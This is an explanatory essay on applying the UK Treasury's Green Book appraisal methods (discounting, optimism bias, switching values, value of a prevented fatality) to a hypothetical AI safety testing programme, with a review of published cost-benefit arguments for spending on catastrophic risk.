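# The UK Treasury's Green Book and the appraisal of AI safety and AI policy

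## How a Green Book appraisal works

The Green Book is the UK government's guidance on appraisal, written by HM Treasury, the finance ministry. Appraisal means assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options before choosing between them. Ministers set the government's goals, and officials use the Green Book to compare ways of reaching them. A separate manual, the Magenta Book, covers evaluation, which means finding out afterwards whether a policy worked.

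HM Treasury published the current edition, *The Green Book (2026)*, in February 2026. Government departments and arm's length bodies (public organisations with some independence from ministers) must follow it when they develop proposals involving significant public spending. The devolved governments in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have also adopted it, and a charity that bids for central government money may have to comply. The appraisal usually forms part of a business case, the document that ministers or the Treasury use to decide whether to approve the spending.

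Green Book principles also apply to regulation. A law that obliged AI companies to test their products might cost the companies a great deal and the government very little, so guidance that covered only public spending would miss most of its effects. When ministers lay new legislation before Parliament, they include a regulatory impact assessment, a published analysis of the law's costs, benefits and alternatives. Officials write it using Green Book principles, within a further set of rules called the Better Regulation Framework.

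Suppose a department wants to spend £100m a year for ten years on a public programme that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. To get the money, the department has to go through four stages: set out the rationale and objectives, draw up a longlist of options, analyse a shortlist in detail, and identify a preferred option.

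### Rationale and objectives

The department must first explain why the government should act, and why businesses, households and charities cannot get the same result by themselves. Economists often point to a market failure, where a market left alone produces an inefficient outcome.

Several of the market failures that HM Treasury lists apply to AI testing. The most obvious is the externality, an effect on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. If a criminal uses a newly released model to shut down a hospital, the patients bear most of the loss, so the developer has too little reason to pay for preventing it. Testing also produces a public good. Once a tester publishes a reliable way to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack, anyone can use the method without leaving less of it for others. Markets undersupply such goods, and flood defences are a standard example. Buyers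 also have imperfect information. A bank that buys an AI system cannot see everything the model can do, and the developer, who knows more, may prefer not to tell. Co-ordination failure arguably applies too, since a company that delays a release for testing loses ground to rivals that don't.

These market failures are a reason to look at options, but they don't show that the programme is worthwhile. A liability law or a duty to publish test results might deal with them more cheaply.

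The department also needs a benchmark, which the Treasury calls business as usual. This is what officials expect to happen if current arrangements continue without the proposal. Under business as usual, developers would still test their own models, if only to protect their reputations, and public bodies with some expertise would still spend their existing budgets. The models would also keep improving, with any dangers that brings.

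Suppose that developers, on their own, would catch seven in ten of the dangerous abilities that government testers would find. Those seven are "deadweight", the Treasury's term for outcomes that would have happened anyway, and only the other three count as benefits of the programme. The estimate of deadweight can greatly change the result of an appraisal, and it is easy to distort. HM Treasury warns that exaggerating the risks of business as usual makes government action look unduly attractive, and that understating them has the opposite effect.

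The appraisal then sets out a theory of change, the chain of cause and effect that leads from the money to the result. The Treasury expects evidence for this chain, not just a diagram of it. In this case, the money might pay for testers and computing power. The testers would get access to a model before release and discover that it can do something dangerous. The developer would then add safeguards or hold the model back, or a minister would step in, and fewer attacks would follow. The link from discovery to action looks the weakest, because even a good test prevents no harm if nobody acts on the findings.

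Objectives have to be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited. The Treasury also prefers them to describe outcomes (fewer AI-assisted attacks) rather than outputs (models tested). This is difficult for this programme because attacks that did not happen are hard to count. "Test every model above a stated size before its UK release, starting in year 2" is measurable, but the programme could meet that objective without making anyone safer. The Treasury does accept output objectives in some cases, such as when a larger programme has already established the need for the output.

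### From longlist to shortlist

The longlist is a wide range of ways to meet the objectives. HM Treasury recommends, but does not require, a tool called the options framework filter. Officials and outside experts meet in workshops and make five choices in order: scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding. For each choice, they rate the best possibility green, workable ones amber and unworkable ones red, and record why. They judge by "critical success factors", such as whether an option meets the objectives, whether public bodies can afford it and whether anyone can deliver it.

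For the testing programme, the scope might range from biological weapons alone to every dangerous ability that anyone has proposed testing for. The solution might be a team of government testers, grants to universities, or a legal duty on developers to hire independent testers. Workshop participants might rate a purely voluntary scheme red at this point if they thought developers would refuse access to the models that most needed testing.

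These steps guard against the temptation to skip straight to detailed costings of an option that somebody already favours.

The result is a shortlist of about five options. Business as usual is always included, even if it fails every objective, because the other options are compared against it. Another is the "do minimum", which only just meets the objectives; here it might mean testing a handful of the largest models for biological and cyber misuse. The £100m-a-year programme would be the preferred way forward, the option that looks best before the detailed analysis. The shortlist usually also includes a more ambitious and a less ambitious version of that programme.

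### What counts, and for how long

Analysts normally appraise the shortlist using social cost-benefit analysis. They put a value in pounds on as many of the effects on UK residents as they reasonably can. If British testers prevented an attack in France, the benefit would normally count only to the extent that it affected UK residents.

The Treasury and other departments publish official monetary values for some effects, including a small reduction in the risk of death, a year of healthy life and various crimes. The testers' salaries count as a cost, but their jobs don't count as a benefit, because the Treasury tells analysts to assume that new posts draw people away from other work. The time that AI companies' staff spend helping the testers is also a social cost, even though no public money pays for it. The sums below exclude it for simplicity.

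Where a benefit depends on an event that may never happen, analysts can calculate an expected value by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Past records supply the probabilities for the daily number of visitors to a clinic, but no such records exist for a biological attack that an AI system made possible. HM Treasury concedes that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective".

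The appraisal also needs a time horizon. The standard for regulations and most other proposals is ten years plus year 0, the year in which costs or benefits begin, and for infrastructure it is 60 years. A department can agree a different period with the Treasury when significant effects last beyond 60 years, as they may with research and development. Under the ten-year standard, the appraisal does not count a disaster that the programme averts in year 15.

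### Discounting

Costs and benefits that arrive at different times need a common scale. Analysts first strip out general inflation and then discount, which means giving later amounts less weight. The Treasury's discount rate, formally the social time preference rate, reflects impatience, an allowance for catastrophe and the expectation that people will be richer later. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance that accompanied the February edition, sets these yearly rates:

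| Years | Standard rate | Rate for effects on life and health |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 1.286% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 1.071% |

The Green Book applies a lower discount rate to life and health because an extra year of life, unlike an extra pound, is not worth less to a richer person. The standard rate falls over time because its components become harder to predict.

For the first 30 years, the weight on an amount in year *t* (its discount factor) is:

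discount factor = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.035)^*t*

Analysts multiply each year's amount by its discount factor and add up the results to get a present value. The choice of rate makes a large difference over long periods. A benefit of £1,000 in year 60 has a present value of £147 at the standard rates and £436 at the health rates. An AI testing programme might produce both health and other benefits, and analysts would have to discount prevented deaths at the health rate and prevented damage to computer systems at the standard rate.

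The programme costs £100m in each of years 0 to 9, in real terms. That £100m counts in full in year 0, as £96.6m in year 1, as £84.2m in year 5 and as £73.4m in year 9. Over the ten years, the present value is about £861m, against £1,000m of actual spending. The University of York (2026) reported that the government adopted a headline rate of 3% in autumn 2026. At that rate the total is about £879m, only 2% more, because all the money is spent within a decade.

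### Optimism bias

The £861m is almost certainly too low. Officials who plan projects tend to understate costs and delays and overstate benefits, which the Treasury calls optimism bias. They must correct for it with explicit percentage adjustments. An illustrative 20% adjustment raises the testing programme's costs from £861m to about £1,033m.

Ideally, a department bases such a percentage on its own history, using the average error in its forecasts for past projects. If it lacks that history, it can use data from similar projects at similar organisations. If it has neither, it can use the generic values in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, supplementary guidance from 2013 that relies on a 2002 study of cost and time overruns by the consultancy Mott MacDonald.

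| Project type | Added to capital cost | Added to duration of works |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% |
| Outsourcing | 0–41% (of operating cost) | n/a |

The upper figures are roughly the average overruns, not the worst, that Mott MacDonald found in projects at the outline business case stage, when a department has analysed its options but not yet signed contracts. Appraisers therefore start from the upper figure and reduce it only as they deal with the causes of overruns. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes an unusual engineering project with an estimated cost of £100m and a starting adjustment of 66%, or £66m. The planners then spend £10m on a measure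 that removes a £30m risk. This raises the project's basic cost to £110m and cuts the adjustment to £36m, so the total falls from £166m to £146m.

AI testing fits this table badly. Software and "leading edge" projects belong under equipment and development, where the range is too wide to be much help. Applied to the whole £861m, it would give anything from £947m to £2,582m. It shouldn't be applied to the whole sum anyway, because it covers capital spending, and a testing programme would probably spend most of its money on salaries and rented computing power. Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend any figure for benefits or for most operating costs. The 20% used here is therefore a placeholder, and a new testing body would have few past forecasts of its own on which to base a replacement.

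The gap is more serious for benefits. The Treasury also wants officials to mark down optimistic benefit estimates, but neither the generic table nor experience provides a figure for how much to mark them down when a programme's whole purpose is to prevent events that may never occur. In that situation, the Treasury tells appraisers to ask how far the benefits could fall short before the proposal stopped being worthwhile.

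### The summary metrics

With costs and benefits in present values, the analysts can compare them. Two measures do most of the work:

net present social value = present value of benefits − present value of costs

benefit-cost ratio = present value of benefits ÷ present value of costs

Net present social value is the total net gain to UK society, in pounds. The benefit-cost ratio is the benefit per pound of cost. Both include only the effects that analysts have managed to price.

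A switching value is the value that an assumption would have to take for the option to stop being value for money. In the usual calculation, the analysts set net present social value to zero and solve for the assumption in question:

present value of benefits − present value of costs = 0

HM Treasury works through a five-year scheme with benefits of £3,540,000 and costs of £2,959,000 in present values. Its net present social value is £581,000 and its benefit-cost ratio is about 1.2. The costs include an initial investment of £2,000,000. If that investment rose by 29% to £2,582,000, its switching value, the scheme's net value would fall to zero. Mott MacDonald's average overrun for ordinary civil engineering, such as new roads, was 44%, so a typical overrun can turn a positive net value negative.

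The AI testing programme costs £1,033m, so the switching value for its total benefits is also £1,033m. If the benefits arrived evenly over years 1 to 10 and were all discounted at the standard rate, they would have to be worth about £124m a year to match the costs.

The Treasury also has a measure for the return on public money alone. Analysts subtract costs outside the public sector from the benefits, then divide the result by the public sector's costs. The £100m-a-year programme and a law that made developers pay for testing themselves could have the same net present social value, but the law could return far more per pound of public money because companies would pay most of the costs.

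### Value for money and the preferred option

The last stage starts with ranking the options by these measures. HM Treasury defines value for money as a "balanced judgement" about the best use of public resources to achieve a proposal's objectives. Officials have to weigh together the priced and unpriced costs and benefits, how well each option meets its objectives, its effect on the public finances, who gains and loses, and the risks.

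The 2026 edition therefore rules out benefit-cost ratio thresholds. Officials should not reject a proposal just because its ratio is below two, for example, and even a ratio below one can be acceptable if the unpriced benefits are large enough. The Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* includes an invented case about industrial pollution on a stretch of coast. The preferred option is a larger clean-up team, with a ratio of 2.3. It is preferred to new regulation, which has a ratio of 2.9 but might deter investment and would move jobs away from low-income households, and to a new technology, which has a ratio of 3.0 but is riskier.

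If analysts can price £400m of the AI testing programme's benefits, mostly in avoided fraud and other crime, its net present social value is minus £633m and its benefit-cost ratio is about 0.4. The proposal would fail if it had to meet a minimum ratio. Under the 2026 guidance, the department can instead use a switching value to show that the unpriced benefits, chiefly to national security, would have to be worth at least £633m to UK residents. Officials must then explain whether that is likely. The calculation is useful because it makes this judgement explicit, but somebody still has to make it. The danger is that an official who wants a project can always call its unpriced benefits large. As a safeguard, the Treasury asks for "rigorous scrutiny" of proposals with low ratios.

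HM Treasury allows these measures only for comparing different ways of meeting the same objectives. Officials can use them to choose between a large AI testing team and a small one, but should not use them to choose between AI testing and a road bypass. A minister therefore cannot work out from the benefit-cost ratio alone how much of the budget AI safety deserves.

If the main benefits cannot be priced, analysts can switch to social cost-effectiveness analysis. They value only the costs in pounds and compare them with benefits measured in another unit, or with a fixed level of benefit that every option delivers. Defence proposals are usually appraised this way, because nobody can convincingly estimate how much one more warship adds to the value of peace. The Treasury regards national security effects as generally hard to price, so a department could reasonably argue for appraising AI testing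 the same way.

The summary measure is then net present unit cost. Despite the name, the Treasury's formula divides the quantity of benefits by the present value of costs:

net present unit cost = quantifiable benefits ÷ present value of costs

If the programme tested 60 models for its £1,033m, each test would cost about £17m. A rival option that tested the same models equally well for £12m each would be better. Ministers would still have to judge whether a test is worth £12m, because cost-effectiveness analysis does not put a value on the tests.

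## The view that ordinary appraisal already justifies more spending on AI safety

Some economists and philosophers think that standard cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. Officials would only have to treat an AI disaster as they treat a dangerous road junction, by estimating how many deaths a measure prevents, putting a value on each, and comparing the total with the cost. The argument works even if officials count only people alive today.

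### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make this case for the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider AI disasters, engineered pandemics and nuclear wars.

Shulman and Thornley take their main probabilities from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example by extinction) over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Together these give at least a 17% risk of global catastrophe per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Because such an event would kill at least five in nine people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in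 one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Shulman and Thornley concede that the AI estimates are the most speculative, and that the danger may be lower this decade than in later ones.

They then propose a package of measures costing about $320bn over ten years, which they round up to $400bn. About $300bn would go on biological threats, including prototype vaccines and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10bn would go on reducing nuclear risk, and up to another $10bn on AI safety research and governance.

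The crucial assumption is that the package would lower the probability of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley don't derive this number. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

Shulman and Thornley value the deaths using the figures that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. The agencies estimate what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, mainly from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 was about $7m to $16.5m per death prevented, and Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of it. They also use a discount rate of 7%, the highest that US regulators recommended, and assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the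 whole benefit at the end.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cut in the probability of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death (five-ninths of that) | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected deaths prevented among 330m Americans | 181,500 |
| Value at $7m per death | $1.27tn |
| Present value after ten years at 7% | $646bn |
| Cost of the package | $400bn |

The benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6. Americans alive today would receive roughly 80% of the benefit, or $517bn, which exceeds the cost even without counting benefits to later generations.

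AI accounts for more than half of the risk in this calculation but only about 3% of the spending, so the result mostly supports preparing for pandemics. Still, the AI work would need to reduce the risk only slightly to be worthwhile. On the same values, $10bn would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000.

### Jones's economic model

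The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) and arrives at much larger sums. He starts with the US government's value of about $10m per life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending removes the risk. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

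Jones then built a model in which the money only partly works. A typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either causes human extinction or doesn't, with a probability that depends on spending, *x*:

extinction risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and future generations are given no weight.

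In the model's baseline, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. Optimal spending drops to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 23.2% if the initial risk is 2%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for each uncertain assumption, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations it was best to spend at least 1%, and in 33% it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

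These percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years comes to about 1.6 years of GDP. By his estimate, removing the whole 1% risk would be worth about 1.2 years of GDP, so removing a third of it would be worth about 0.4. The cause seems to be that the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks. When both are measured in years, the best level of spending in his baseline is zero. It rises to about 8% of GDP a year if the initial risk is 5%, at the low end of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. The case for very large spending therefore depends on a higher risk, or more effective safety work, than his baseline assumes.

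*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, contains a similar estimate. They calculate that even if the risk were about 1%, it would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. But that figure is for removing the risk completely, which no available policy would do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence (one with goals that conflict with ours) would harm people, without examining what incentives it would have to help or harm them.

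### What a prevented death is worth in the UK

British officials would use a lower figure than $7m or $10m. HM Treasury tells them to use the value of a prevented fatality, which is a price for small changes in the risk of death. Suppose a safer junction cuts that risk by one in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, preventing one death on average. If each person values the reduction at £24, the value of a prevented fatality is £2.4m. The Treasury stresses that this is not the value of a life, and that officials should not use it in emergencies or rescues.

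The official figure appears in the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), a regularly updated set of values for transport appraisal. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £2,411,659 per person killed on the roads (in 2023 prices, despite the title). About two-thirds of the casualty costs of a fatal collision are for pain, grief and suffering, and most of the rest is for lost output. Trott (2024) explained in *Roads*, a parliamentary answer for the Treasury, that the government raises the value every year in line with inflation and real incomes, so the figure in 2026 prices is somewhat higher.

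Shulman and Thornley's package looks much worse with British numbers. For the UK's 69m residents, a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of global catastrophe is worth about £80bn. The package would cost about £300bn at $1.33 to the pound, so if Britain paid for all of it, the benefit-cost ratio would be about 0.27. The gap is still smaller than one rough objection implies, which is that the benefits would be 25 times smaller because the UK has a fifth of the American population and puts a fifth of the value on preventing each death. The official UK value is more than a fifth of $7m, and the Treasury discounts effects on life and health at 1.5% a year, not 7%.

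Britain wouldn't have to pay for AI safety alone. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries share the cost of measures that are too expensive for any one of them, although such agreements are hard to reach. A government can also choose smaller measures.

### The break-even calculation

The AI testing programme in the running example costs £1,033m. A switching value shows how much it would have to reduce the probability of a disaster to be worth that much:

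cut in probability needed = present cost ÷ (deaths × value per death × discount factor)

Suppose the disaster would happen in year 10 and kill 690,000 people, about 1% of UK residents. The discount factor at the health rate is 0.8617. With a round £2m per death, the programme breaks even if it lowers the probability by about 0.09 percentage points:

£1,033m ÷ (690,000 × £2m × 0.8617) = 0.00087

With the official figure of £2,411,659, the answer falls to about 0.072 percentage points, or one in 1,400. Each UK resident would then pay about £15 to reduce their own risk of death by seven in a million.

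The assumed size of the disaster makes the largest difference:

| UK deaths in year 10 | Cut in probability needed | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 6,900 | 7.2 percentage points | 1 in 14 |
| 69,000 | 0.72 percentage points | 1 in 140 |
| 690,000 | 0.072 percentage points | 1 in 1,400 |
| 6.9m | 0.0072 percentage points | 1 in 14,000 |
| 38.3m (five in nine residents) | 0.0013 percentage points | 1 in 77,000 |

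The discount rate matters much less over ten years. Raising it from 1.5% to 3.5% moves the break-even point for 690,000 deaths from 0.072 to 0.088 percentage points.

The choice of official value can matter more, because British public bodies don't all use the same one. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) compares values for a quality-adjusted life year, which is one year in perfect health. The Green Book figure is £70,000 in 2020/21 prices. The health department used it to value the benefits of raising the legal age for buying tobacco at £417m. NICE, the body that decides which medicines the health service should buy, generally uses £20,000 to £30,000. If each death in the disaster meant losing 40 healthy years, the break-even point would be about 0.06 percentage points using the Green Book figure and between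 0.14 and 0.22 using NICE's range.

All these sums leave out the injuries and economic damage the programme might prevent, along with any other benefits. If it produced £400m of other benefits, such as avoided fraud, the cut needed would fall to about 0.044 percentage points.

### Weak parts and guessed effects

Critics of Shulman and Thornley's calculation point out that a package can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole while some of its parts fail. If half of the $400bn produced three-quarters of the $646bn benefit, the other $200bn would produce only about $161bn, and a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would not spend it. The critics also object that the estimated reduction in risk is a guess. If it were 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1, the whole package would fail.

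The authors mainly reply that they chose cautious figures throughout. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and this alone brings the benefit-cost ratio above 5. If they also use the Department of Transportation's main value of $11.8m per death and a 3% discount rate, the ratio exceeds 20. They argue that each part of the package could plausibly pass under assumptions like these. Thornley agrees that a fuller analysis should examine the parts separately, and adds that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

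The reply is convincing about the value per death and the discount rate, because anyone can check that it uses the least favourable official figures. It is weaker on the cut in risk, because 0.5 is as much a guess as 0.1. There is also little reason to assume that such guesses are unbiased, given that the Treasury makes officials correct for optimism bias.

The case for the pandemic measures is better supported than the case for AI safety because it can draw on a record of past pandemics, and AI safety has no comparable record. Shulman and Thornley note that pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16tn. Cutting the yearly probability of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32bn a year, more than their pandemic measures cost.

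Officials can identify weak parts of the spending by calculating a switching value for each part. If testing for biological weapons took £300m of the £1,033m, that work alone would have to lower the probability of the 690,000-death disaster by about 0.021 percentage points to justify its cost. If that looked implausible, officials could drop the testing and keep the rest.

The guesswork is harder to remove, because officials still have to judge whether the programme would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. That depends partly on the risk under business as usual. If the disaster has a 1% probability, the programme has to remove about 7% of the risk. If the probability is 0.1%, it has to remove 72%. Below 0.072%, even a programme that removed all the risk would cost more than the value of preventing those deaths.

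Breaking the judgement into steps helps a little, because people who disagree about the programme can see which numbers they disagree about. To take invented numbers, suppose the disaster has a 1% probability under business as usual, and there is a 30% chance that government testers would catch the dangerous ability when developers would not. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that somebody acts on the warning, and a 50% chance that the action works. Multiplying these gives a 0.075 percentage point reduction in risk, which is just enough to justify the programme. If the initial risk is 0.9% instead, the programme fails.

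### Ord's proposal to Parliament

Cheaper proposals face a lower bar. After Covid-19 exposed gaps in British planning, Ord sent Parliament a costed plan for managing extreme risks. Ord, in *Three lines of defence*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at very roughly one in six, and proposed a structure borrowed from industry:

| Part | Role | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
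| Eight risk units inside departments | Manage extreme risks from day to day | £2.08m |
| A deputy national security adviser, with an Office for Risk Management | Answer for extreme risks across government | £999,000 |
| An independent National Extreme Risks Institute | Audit the government's work and advise it | £1.02m |

Ord estimated that the structure would cost £4.12m a year. A further £4.14m a year would let the new adviser start making changes, for a total of £8.26m. He also reported that philanthropists might contribute about £5m. One of the eight units would work on AI, with three civil servants and a budget of £260,000 a year. Its possible projects included tracking progress in AI research and bringing technical experts into government. Another unit would push for changes to the Green Book, including its discount rate.

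Ord claimed that better management of extreme risks had an expected value of millions of lives and billions of pounds, but he didn't show how he reached those figures. The break-even formula gives a rough test. Over ten years, with the same discounting and 20% optimism adjustment as the testing programme, his plan would cost about £85m. It would break even if it lowered the probability of the 690,000-death disaster by about 0.006 percentage points, or one in 17,000.

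That threshold is low, but most of the money would pay for people who identify risks and press departments to act. The larger measures they recommended would need separate funding and appraisals. Ord's costing for the AI unit, for instance, excludes the computing power he wanted to offer free to safety researchers.

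## The view that the method undervalues catastrophic and long-term risks

Ord also wanted the Green Book itself to change. Critics of the method think officials who follow it closely would leave out most of what an AI catastrophe could destroy. They object to the discount rate and to the rules on whose losses count, how far ahead an appraisal extends and how to treat rare events.

### Whose losses count

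HM Treasury limits appraisals to effects on UK residents, excluding visitors and "potential residents". If an AI disaster killed 1% of people everywhere, more than 80 million would die, but a British appraisal would include only about 690,000 of them. If other governments used the same rule, each would count only its own residents' deaths, and every country could reject a measure whose combined benefits far exceeded its cost.

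Appraisals of overseas aid are one exception, because they include benefits to the recipient country. An aid programme that gave AI testing tools to poorer countries could therefore count the lives it saved there. For domestic programmes the rule is deliberate, and the obvious defence is that ministers answer to British residents, who pay for these programmes.

"Potential residents" probably refers to people who might move to Britain, since the phrase appears next to "visitors". Read literally, it might also cover people who haven't been born yet, but the Treasury can't mean to exclude them. It publishes discount rates for more than a century ahead and lists nuclear waste storage among projects whose effects may last beyond 60 years, and almost everyone who benefits in year 100 is unborn today.

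The official values still leave a gap when the disaster is extinction. They apply to changes in the length or quality of people's lives, and do not cover people who never exist because humanity has died out. An appraisal would count the deaths of the last generation but not the absence of later ones. This is a very large omission for anyone who thinks the loss of humanity's future is the worst part of extinction.

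### The ten-year horizon

The standard ten-year horizon for regulations reduces the value of later benefits much more than discounting does. At the 3.5% rate, a benefit of £1bn in year 11 has a present value of £685m if the appraisal includes that year, and nothing if it stops at year 10. If a safety law produced the same benefit every year for 125 years, a ten-year appraisal would count only about 28% of the present value.

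Departments can agree a longer period with the Treasury for effects that last beyond 60 years, and AI safety research could easily qualify. A law on AI testing might also qualify, but the ten-year default would apply unless the department made the case for a longer period.

A longer horizon would also require officials to forecast AI decades ahead. They could extend their estimate of the testing programme's benefits to year 60, but they would have little idea what AI models will be like by then, or whether today's tests will still work on them.

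### Rare outcomes

HM Treasury gives very little specific guidance on tail risks, which are rare outcomes with extreme costs. It asks officials to consider them "proportionately", gives a pandemic as an example, and warns that the usual ways of expressing uncertainty often miss them.

That warning matters because the Treasury normally defines a central estimate as the most likely value, although officials may sometimes use an expected value instead. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 690,000 people, a loss of about £1.7tn at the official value per death. The most likely loss is zero, and so are both ends of a range that covers 90% of the possibilities, but the expected loss is £1.7bn. Officials could report any of these and still follow the guidance, but only the expected loss gives ministers a reason to act.

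The Treasury uses "proportionately" to mean that the effort put into an appraisal should match the proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk, so a programme aimed at a catastrophe should get a thorough analysis of the catastrophe. But officials can easily satisfy the instruction with a sentence or two. The rules on climate change are much firmer. For any proposal that lasts until 2040 or later, officials must consider at least two scenarios, one with 2°C of warming and one with 4°C, though they don't have to give either a probability. The Treasury could write a similar rule for AI, with one scenario in which progress stalls and another in which AI systems become able to do most work.

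The Treasury also tells officials to ignore effects on GDP when they compare options, because most proposals are too small to change the national economy noticeably. This reasoning fails for a measure that might prevent an economic collapse. Officials can still count the damage to businesses and households, but they would have to add up the separate losses themselves.

Critics sometimes overlook that the Treasury generally treats national security effects as unmonetisable, and defines national security broadly enough to include cyber security and public safety. A department can therefore recommend a testing programme without pricing the attacks it prevents. If it uses cost-effectiveness analysis, the Treasury's formula discounts the costs but not the benefits, so a later benefit counts as much as an earlier one. But ministers then see a precise cost next to a benefit described in words, and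 may give the cost more attention than it deserves.

### What the 3.5% is made of

The discount rate comes from the Ramsey Rule, a standard formula in welfare economics, with an extra term for catastrophe:

discount rate = δ + μ*g* + L

3.5% = 0.5% + (1.0 × 2.0%) + 1.0%

The first term, δ, represents impatience, and the middle term reflects rising incomes. The Treasury assumes that consumption per person grows by 2% a year (*g*), and that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich (μ = 1). The final 1% is the catastrophic risk term, L. The lower rate for life and health omits the middle term but still includes L.

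A fixed L is reasonable for a bypass, which has no effect on the chance of a catastrophe. Officials can mark down its later benefits because there may be nobody around to use it. AI safety work, however, is meant to reduce that chance. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all later benefits is 1% a year. The chance of getting through a century without one is about 37%. If a programme cut the yearly risk to 0.9%, that chance would rise to about 40%, making any benefit expected in year 100 roughly a tenth more likely to arrive. An appraisal with a fixed L leaves out this gain. It also marks down the value of the deaths the programme prevents in later decades, on the grounds that a catastrophe might come first.

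Officials can avoid part of the problem by estimating the cut in risk and counting it as a benefit, as a break-even calculation does. They should then remove the same risk from L to avoid counting it twice, but they can't tell how much to remove. Freeman and Groom (2026) point out in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, that the old L combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that projects become obsolete, "each in unspecified quantities". Existential risk is probably a small part of it. Even Ord's estimate of one in six over a century is about 0.18% a year, less than a fifth of L.

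On its own, a 1% discount rate removes less than 10% of the value of a benefit in year 10, but about 63% of the value of one in year 100.

### The 2026 review

Freeman and Groom published their review in June 2026 and rebuilt the rate from the beginning. They cut expected growth from 2% to 1.5%, because the old figure was the average for 1949 to 1999 and growth has been slower since. They raised μ to 1.25. They also added a new term of minus 0.5% for rare disasters, since the possibility of a severe economic shock is a reason to put more aside for the future:

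0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They compared this with a survey, other countries' guidance and the return on inflation-linked government bonds, and settled on 2% as the rate for risk-free benefits.

They then added 1% and kept the name L, which had stood for the chance that a catastrophe wipes out the benefits. L now accounts for the tendency of most public projects to provide the most benefit when the country is already doing well. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom than in a slump, so it provides most of its benefits when people need them least. Adding the 1% gives a standard rate of 3%.

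By contrast, some public measures against severe risks to society pay off most in a crisis. Freeman and Groom call these social insurance projects, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism measures designed to avert the largest attacks. They recommend an L of minus 0.5% for these projects, which gives a rate of 1.5%. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone whose income has halved, so a project that pays out after a crash is worth more than its average payout suggests.

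The change removes the oddest feature of the old L, which was that the chance of society being destroyed reduced the value of preventing its destruction. But the new terms still don't cover extinction. They describe disasters that leave people alive but poorer, and they depend on the value of an extra pound to the survivors. The review's 15-page summary mentions existential risk once, as something the old L contained, and doesn't mention AI. Freeman and Groom also wrote technical annexes with chapters on rare disasters and catastrophic risk, but none of the chapter or section headings refers to AI or existential risk. One section uses models by the economists Robert Barro, Robert Pindyck and Neng Wang, which treat a catastrophe as a sudden loss of output or capital.

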